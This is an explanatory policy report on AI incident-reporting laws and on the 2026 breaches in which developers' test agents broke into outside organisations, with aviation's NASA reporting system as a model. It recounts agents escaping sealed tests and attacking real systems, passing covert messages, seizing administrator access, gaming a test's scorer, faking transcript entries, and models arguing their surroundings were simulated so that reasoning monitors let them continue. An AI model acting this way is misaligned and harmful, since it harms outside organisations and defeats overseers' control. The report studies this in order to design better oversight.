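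- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
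- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed, so it is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to report near misses. It is narrow, and would not cover Alder's case, because the agent deceived nobody at Alder and an unpaid invoice is not close to catastrophic.

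New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model closely but sets a much shorter deadline. Tam also mentions a Connecticut law that focuses on companies' internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, including for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act requires providers to report whether or not they sign.

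| Rules | In force | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
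| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | None fixed | Affected parties, two federal centres and the public | None |

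These deadlines start when a developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that delay. It also reports that 84 days passed between a breach by an OpenAI agent in Australia and the company's notice to the Australian government. For delays of this kind, better monitoring might help more than stricter deadlines.

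California exempts the reports from its public-records law. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary of the reports each year. In the EU, officials who receive reports must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the code, a signatory follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

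Both systems keep reports fairly private, and neither provides a fast way to warn other developers. A yearly summary would reach Birch long after its release. For a warning scheme, the lack of a fast warning matters more than any difference in the deadlines.

### The Hugging Face breach under each set of rules

California took the view that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for a critical safety incident, which is easy to understand from the wording of SB 53. The first and third forms of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and the second requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. Only the fourth leaves much room for argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking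 ability, so the exception might not have helped it, but someone would still have to show both the deception and the higher risk.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its triggers resemble California's, so the same breach in 2027 would probably not meet them either, and the 72-hour deadline would not apply.

OpenAI did notify the EU. This is unsurprising because OpenAI has signed the code of practice, under which a model's attack on another company's systems appears to be a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days. It is less clear whether the Act itself required the notice. Its list of serious harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and its duties apply to models on the European market, whereas the agents were running in an internal test. A careful company might well notify the AI Office without conceding that it had to, so the notice alone does not settle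 the question. The EU also could not fine model providers until 2 August, some weeks after the breach.

The definition in the federal practices fits the breach best, because agents in an evaluation took significant actions that nobody had directed and compromised an outside system in the process. Had the practices existed in July, they would have called for OpenAI to notify Hugging Face, report voluntarily to the two federal centres and give some public account. OpenAI could have ignored all of this without breaking a rule. The American laws that carry fines have definitions that probably exclude the breach.

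### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, addressed this gap in the seven recommendations of its September brief. Its proposed duty to report near misses would apply to Alder, which currently has no duty to report to anyone. The brief also proposes requiring developers to plan their repairs, which would give the recipient of a report something to check afterwards, unlike a bare notice that something went wrong.

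A legislature that adopted the first idea would need to define a near miss. It could use the federal definition but would need to tighten it, because lawyers could argue at length over which risks were "reasonably foreseeable", and an agent that tries many things in a day might produce dozens of doubtful cases. A list of specific events, such as an attempt to contact a live outside system from a closed test, would be easier to apply. But it would miss kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, which are the most useful ones for a warning scheme to collect.

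*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under a common federal framework that individual agencies could adapt to their own fields. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, and they and their staff could volunteer others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could also submit reports. Its main argument is that mandatory and voluntary reporting both leave gaps in the data, because a mandatory system collects only incidents that meet its reporting criteria and a voluntary one collects only what companies choose to report. Outsiders may notice harm that a company has missed or not disclosed.

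The events of 2026 support including outsiders. According to CNA, developers often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California already includes outsiders in a modest way by letting members of the public use the state's reporting mechanism. But outsiders cannot see inside a closed test, so Alder's message would stay hidden unless an employee came forward.

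California may go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). These recommendations did not change any legal duties that year.

### Whether wider duties would make reports worse

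The usual objection to wider reporting duties is that companies would respond with short, defensive reports written by lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a large number of minor reports would make the serious ones easy to miss. Some evidence supports both concerns.

The National Law Review points out that the voluntary federal practices do not mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court. It recommends that companies, where appropriate, run their incident investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction. This is sensible advice for the client, but companies may then work hardest to keep their most candid accounts of failures private. A duty backed by fines would give lawyers more reason to repeat this advice.

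SB 53 also requires very little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. A developer could comply without explaining which control failed. If California only lowered its reporting threshold, it would receive more of these short statements, and Birch's engineers could do little with them.

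The worry about too many reports is harder to assess. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The article's tally rises to more than 80 when it adds other documented cases. A small office could read even that many in full. Near misses would be far more numerous, though nobody has published a count, and a duty to report them all could well produce as much paperwork as the Forum predicts.

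But the objection depends on companies reporting candidly when they are free to choose, and the events of 2026 give little evidence that they do. Almost all of the late disclosures came from companies that no American incident law clearly required to disclose sooner. If they had filed even thin reports on time, someone would at least have known that an event had happened and whom to ask about it.

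This favours splitting reporting into two parts. The law could require a brief notice of a defined set of incidents and the most serious near misses, with a penalty for failing to report. The detailed account, with the transcripts and the engineers' view of the cause, could go to a recipient that does not punish, under whatever legal protection legislators will give. Wei and Heim treat the choice between regulatory and non-regulatory recipients as a basic design decision, and the federal practices already point towards non-regulatory ones by directing voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA. But both belong to the same executive branch as the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, so a cautious lawyer at Alder would want to know in writing what the latter two could see.

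## What happened in 2026 when one developer's incident became public?

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three breaches that nobody had noticed, and by the end of September Meta and Google had admitted to breaches as well. No American law clearly required these companies to say anything, so the episode is probably the best evidence so far that one company's disclosure can make others look for the same problem. That evidence is good for Anthropic but much weaker for Meta and Google, whose cases seem to have come out through the press.

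### How OpenAI learned of its own breach

The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company said it had found an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model had powered them.

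OpenAI did not at first know that it was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later an alert led its staff to odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, but they did not connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked for these credentials to be cancelled and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI published a statement the next day.

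OpenAI had found suspicious agents but did not know of a victim, while Hugging Face had detected an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Matching records like these is one of the main jobs of a neutral body, but here the two security teams did it themselves because OpenAI could tell from the stolen credentials whom to contact.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the warning signs before the first break-in at Hugging Face could have triggered an earlier response. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut the server down, and the tests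 resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw that the agents had used. Security teams regularly report software flaws to vendors, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to say, but they had no comparable routine for reporting what the agents had done. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating.

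If a rule had required a confidential report within four business days, as SAFE's draft proposes, OpenAI's report would have been due on 9 July, counting from Sunday 5 July. That was two days before the break-in. SAFE's draft might not have covered the event, because the server belonged to OpenAI, but the federal agencies' later definition of a control incident probably would have. Even then, the report would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had read it immediately and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

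### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives that statement as the reason. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its tests of hacking ability on the first day, and by the second day it had identified three incidents across six runs.

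In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The models then broke into three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Its disclosure is more impressive than OpenAI's because no victim was asking questions.

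OpenAI's agents had got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. A warning limited to OpenAI's flaw would therefore have been little use to Anthropic. Knowing the outcome, a model on the live internet during a supposedly sealed test, helped because Anthropic could search for it whatever the cause. If a warning described Alder's near miss as "an agent in a closed test wrote to a real business", Birch could search in the same way.

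In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic discovered a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth breach, from January. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found no other case "of similar or worse severity". That does not rule out milder cases, including the near misses that would be useful to a warning scheme.

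Automated searches of this kind can miss incidents. Anthropic tested some new monitoring tools on the known incidents and found that those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the harmful software. The model had written an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it.

### The contractor behind several breaches

Meta's case became public on 5 August, when Mann reported for The Information, citing unnamed people, that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the breach that day, a Wednesday, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates The Information's report to Thursday, but this is probably a mistake, because it also says Meta's confirmation came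 after the report. Meta would not give NPR (2026) more detail about what its model had done.

Google took longer, confirming in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to Willison's blog (2026).

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, links these cases. All four of Anthropic's breaches occurred in tests that Irregular had built. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular told NPR that the Meta incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Google's breaches also happened during an Irregular test. The account of those breaches also mentions an OpenAI incident involving Irregular, presumably separate from the Hugging Face attack, which started in OpenAI's own test environment.

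The example of Alder's testing firm, with a gap that several clients might share, now seems more realistic. An Anthropic model got out of an Irregular test in January, other models did so from April onwards, and Gemini did so in May. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. If someone had spotted the January breach and alerted Irregular's other clients, they could have checked their connections before the later tests. This is the clearest case from 2026 in which a warning might have prevented harm.

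It is still uncertain whether a single fault caused all of these breaches. The companies' statements establish a common contractor and a common kind of error, but the same setting may not have been wrong each time. Meta blamed Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and promised repairs as though it were responsible. Engineers elsewhere would learn more from Anthropic's statement because it includes checks that the developer could have made, such as testing the connection before each run and watching the logs during it.

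### How long detection and notice took

The table sets out the main dates, all in 2026. "Not stated" marks a date missing from the companies' statements and the press accounts.

| Incident | Event | Detected by the developer | Victim told | Government told | Published | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; link found 20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, by Hugging Face; EU, date not stated, by OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's statement 21 July | Hugging Face |
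| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | Not stated | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August or soon after | By September | Not stated | September | Anthropic |
| UK government test of an Anthropic model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A government body ran the test | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| One company (Meta) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | The Information |
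| Three companies (Google) | May | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | September | Apparently the press; Google confirmed |
| Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 84 days after the breach | Not stated | Not stated |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Not stated | Not stated | October | Anthropic |
| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | October | Anthropic |

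In the British case, unlike the others, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

In the Hugging Face case, eight days passed between the first break-in and the alert at OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day later and the public a day after that. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July, which would make the first delay ten days. Anthropic's earliest breach among the first three happened in April, and the company took between 85 and 114 days to find it. It took another three days to notify the victims and six to publish. The January breach went unnoticed for at least six months.

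Where a developer has given all the dates, it took much longer to notice the breach than to report it. This may not hold for the other companies. Google's breaches became public at least three months after they happened, but Google could have known about them for most of that time or for only a few days. The 84 days in the Australian case likewise include both the time OpenAI took to notice and any time it then spent deciding whom to tell.

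The figures also depend on what counts as noticing. Counting from around 26 May, when OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet, the company had about 46 days to prevent the first break-in. On the same day in May, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI described this episode in its technical report 92 days later and has found no evidence that it was connected with the July attack. A reporting deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident would fall at very different times depending on whether one engineer's observation is enough or management must first reach a conclusion.

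### How the explanations changed

Anthropic published an account quickly in July, and some of it was wrong. It described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what they were asked in a badly configured test. The models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value.

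Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, still took offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

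In July, Anthropic had given as one ground for cautious optimism that its most recent model stopped after recognising that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, so its stopping may have been luck. The September account also mentions that another model had deleted records at one victim, which the July account had not.

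These corrections would change what another developer should do. Someone at Birch who read the July account would check the network settings and rewrite the instructions to the model. After reading the September account, she would also want to test how Birch's agent behaves when those precautions fail. Anthropic now runs such a test, using a misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted systems.

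Anthropic defended the July version by saying it wanted to disclose quickly. This is reasonable, because the victims needed to know about the breaches well before anyone could finish months of experiments. But Anthropic could have published the same facts without committing itself to an explanation. Its count of three breaches was also provisional, although it promised to update the account if details changed.

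OpenAI's account changed too. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, and that its own security team had discovered the activity. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's side, but did not mention the missed signs of May, June and early July. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had also used four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Outside reviewers then concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve properly, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

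Hugging Face, the victim, also revised its findings. Dubach tracked the edits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They corrected the length of the attack and the role of an outside party. He thought the first notice expressed about the right level of certainty, since Hugging Face was still assessing the effects on customers and partners.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how its agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's own report. The reviewers had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had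 used an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The reviewers tested some of this by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had planned to give them two days on site, but it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps.

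OpenAI decided which dates the reviewers could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.) The terms excluded the earlier episodes in training, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word on why staff who saw signs of trouble in May and June let the work continue, which is the question most relevant to a warning scheme.

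The records may be incomplete. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, so METR could not rule out deletions. It also found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

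OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the review. According to METR, it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text indicates. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. More worryingly, METR admitted that it had considered whether a harsh review would discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced its drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reviewer that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient that a reviewer with the power to demand access would not have.

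METR's later agreement with Anthropic looks better. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

Congress had less success getting information. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, he called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). He had asked which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and when its rules required staff to tell management, victims and the government about an incident. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs.

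A neutral body would need to ask most of these questions. One was whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Later that month, the company disclosed the fourth. Its September assessment also included the results of follow-up experiments that Casar had requested, and a public copy of the worst transcript. Anthropic may have planned to publish all of this anyway.

### Did one disclosure cause the others?

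OpenAI's statement very likely prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic gave the statement as its reason and started searching within two days, though the breaches had been in its records for months, the oldest for six months or more. Neither of the victims it reached had complained. Casar criticized Anthropic on this point, writing that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The main doubt comes from his unanswered question about earlier signs. If someone at Anthropic had already noticed something odd, OpenAI's statement may only have made it easier to investigate.

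Anthropic's decision to publish the results was separate, and pressure from the press may have contributed to it. By 24 July, AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president was avoiding journalists' questions. Anthropic could see the pressure on a company that seemed evasive. It had also told three outside organisations about the breaches, and any of them might have made the breaches public.

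OpenAI had even less freedom to stay silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found an OpenAI server's name in its evidence. It had also gone to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The chain of disclosures therefore began with a victim that was good at detecting intruders. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, as Anthropic's models did, OpenAI would still have had its 19 July alert, but it could more easily have kept the matter private.

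Meta's case is ambiguous because the company has not said when it found the breach. It may have searched its records after Anthropic urged other developers to do so on 30 July. Irregular may instead have alerted it privately after hearing from Anthropic on 27 July. That would be evidence that warnings through a supplier work, with public disclosure playing little part. Or Meta may have known for months. The dates fit all three explanations, and Meta confirmed the breach only once The Information had the story.

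Anthropic's public warning on 30 July named Irregular, a Google contractor, which gave Google good reason to check its own tests with the firm. More than a month passed before Google publicly confirmed any breaches. Its search may have been slow, or it may have found the breaches quickly and kept them quiet.

Legal duties explain little of this, since the American laws probably did not apply and nothing suggests that European rules led Anthropic to search. Political pressure mostly came later. Casar sent his first letter after Anthropic and Meta had made their disclosures. The letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), which called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, responded to Meta's admission. Such letters could have influenced Anthropic's fuller account in September, or Google's confirmation, but not the earlier disclosures.

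Nobody knows how many events remain undisclosed. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later admissions make a pattern more plausible but do not show how large it is. Press reports also claim that OpenAI, even under intense scrutiny, did not disclose an earlier episode involving a public wiki.

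METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so it cannot be compared directly with TechRadar's tally of more than 80 cases. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave.

Anthropic's July review comes closest to providing a rate. It counted only successful break-ins and found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained another breach. Casar had asked more broadly how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told anyone. He said Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

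## How can a neutral body collect candid reports?

US aviation gets candid reports by having people send them to an agency that cannot punish anyone, deleting the names, and waiving penalties for people who report honest mistakes. An AI scheme could find a similar agency fairly easily. Deleting names would work far less well, because with only a handful of companies it is easier to guess which one a report came from. Nobody has yet promised frontier developers a waiver like the one pilots have.

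### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. Today, Alder could likewise fix its bookkeeping agent and tell its own staff without warning Birch.

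The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first tried to collect reports itself. Its 1975 programme promised not to use them against the people who sent them, but pilots and others in the industry did not trust an agency that could also discipline them, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, a director of the programme's successor. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement powers, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

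NASA is not fully separate from the regulator, since the FAA pays for ASRS and both agencies belong to the executive branch. But the FAA has agreed not to seek the reports or anything that would identify the people involved, and NASA may not hand such material over. Both rules are in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that governs the scheme. Since 1979 a federal regulation has also barred the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

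Anyone can file a report, including mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general-aviation pilots, and 1,302 from flight attendants. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme's approval, makes clear that the reporters are individuals, not companies.

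### What happens to a report

Each report comes with a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles the report. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event into one record, which would prevent Alder's near miss from being counted twice. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes identifying details, including company names, and returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report.

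The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not protect reports of crimes or accidents. NASA forwards these reports, with names attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the National Transportation Safety Board (for accidents). ASRS therefore collects near misses, lesser violations and hazards, and NASA does not have to withhold information about crashes from investigators.

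When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, but cannot order a repair. Urgent cases go out as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings, for example, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X". NASA also publishes a searchable public database and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with excerpts from reports.

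Reporters also get something for themselves. Reynard separates two kinds of protection. Use immunity means that the regulator cannot use the report as evidence. Transactional immunity means that it waives the penalty. The FAA grants both, although it may still record a violation, and it remains free to act on evidence from elsewhere. It waives fines and licence suspensions on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
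- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver was broader before 1979. Reynard believed that the FAA would eventually have abolished both the broad waiver and the reporting system. He could imagine a successful system without any waiver of penalties, but he considered use immunity essential.

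### Why report counts are not accident rates

NASA says it now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month, although it received fewer in February 2026. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

None of these figures measures how dangerous flying is, because they also change with the number of flights and the way reports are submitted. Intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 reports to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected roughly 126,000 ASRS reports a year, including about 107,100 that airlines would forward from their internal systems. When an airline starts forwarding reports, the total can rise by thousands even if the number of mistakes in the air stays the same.

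The FAA says that some people have never heard of ASRS, that motivation to report differs between professions, and that some people report mainly to protect themselves. It advises against using the data to determine trends but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. The public database is a further selection, since fewer than 20% of reports enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

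If Alder files more reports than Birch, the neutral body learns very little about which company has the safer agents. Estimating a rate requires someone other than the reporters to choose the cases. The National Research Council makes this argument for sample surveys, which can give statistically valid rates for events such as bird strikes. The AI equivalent might be a random sample of each developer's agent transcripts.

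### How rival airlines pool their data

In October 2007, the FAA and the industry started a second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), for data that companies hold. The non-profit MITRE manages the airlines' data. By MITRE's count, participation grew from four airlines to 46, which account for over 99% of US airline operations. The airlines contribute employees' safety reports and digital flight data. The flight data include uneventful flights, so analysts can work out how often a type of event happens.

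Airlines seem to keep ownership of their data. ASIAS describes the data as "proprietary". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, each airline signs an agreement with MITRE that gives analysts network access to data without names. That looks like permission to use the data, though only the agreements could settle who legally owns it. In return, participants are among the first to see the results.

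An executive board of government and industry members decides which studies to authorise. ASIAS's *About* page limits use of the information to system-wide safety issues and rules out punishment. An airline can compare its performance with the whole industry's. The published rules do not appear to allow comparisons between named airlines, since the shared data carry no names and a ranking of airlines would be hard to justify as a study of a system-wide problem.

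An AI scheme would do better to put its restrictions on the use of reports in writing. CANSO (2024), the trade body for organisations that run air traffic control, does this in its data-sharing principles, which forbid commercial, competitive, punitive and litigation uses of what members share. Without such a clause, a developer could use a rival's honest reports to promote its own products.

### Who could hold AI reports

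Both aviation systems receive funding from the regulator but keep its enforcement staff from seeing the raw reports, so NIST's place in the executive branch does not rule it out. However, NIST lacks a written promise from the agencies that could punish a developer. The NSA is a poorer candidate because foreign developers such as Mistral would hesitate to report their AI agents' worst failures to an American intelligence agency.

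The promise would be harder to draft than the FAA's. A pilot mostly worries about one regulator, while a frontier developer may have to answer to two federal agencies, California, New York and the EU, and a promise from one would not bind the others. Reynard also notes that most aviation incidents create no liability, which was not true of the break-ins of 2026.

A non-profit in MITRE's position could hold the developers' logs and run only the analyses that a joint board approves. It would need secure funding. METR worried that it might receive fewer invitations after a harsh review, whereas NASA does not need an invitation from an airline. Cost should not be an obstacle, since NASA's contract for handling reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report on the 2025 estimate. An AI body would have far fewer reports but would spend much more on each, because someone has to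 read the transcripts.

An AI body would also have to check reports with other people. Reynard writes that NASA's ASRS analysts may not do this. The restriction works in aviation because one mistaken report among thousands matters little, and an alert is usually a request to check a sign or a chart. If an AI body has three reports, a mistaken one is a third of its evidence. It would have to ask Alder for logs, so it could not return the strip and discard the reporter's name as quickly as NASA does.

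### Hiding one developer among five

Suppose the neutral body warns that an agent in a closed test wrote to a real business, but leaves out the developer's name. If five developers are equally likely to be the source, each has a 20% chance of being the one involved. If the warning also mentions a mail tool that only two of the five use, readers can rule out the other three, and the chance for each of the remaining two rises to 50%. One more detail may be enough to identify the developer.

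Rivals can identify the company in a report more easily than ordinary readers can. If Birch knows that the event was not its own, it starts with four candidates, at 25% each. If Birch is also the only other company that uses the mail tool, it knows that the report is about Alder, while the public would still put the chance at 50%.

The starting figure of 20% is too low if Alder runs more agent tests than the other developers. If it runs as many as the other four combined, and incidents are proportional to tests, readers should start with a 50% probability that the incident was Alder's. If the other four also run equal numbers of tests, Alder runs four times as many as Birch, so the probability rises to 80% once the mail tool narrows the field to those two.

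Individual reporters are harder to identify in aviation than in AI, because pilots file thousands of reports a month. Even so, the ASRS database left out the make and model of the aircraft until 1995 as a precaution. The equivalent for AI would be to leave out the model, the tools and the testing firm, but this would also remove most signs that incidents had a common cause.

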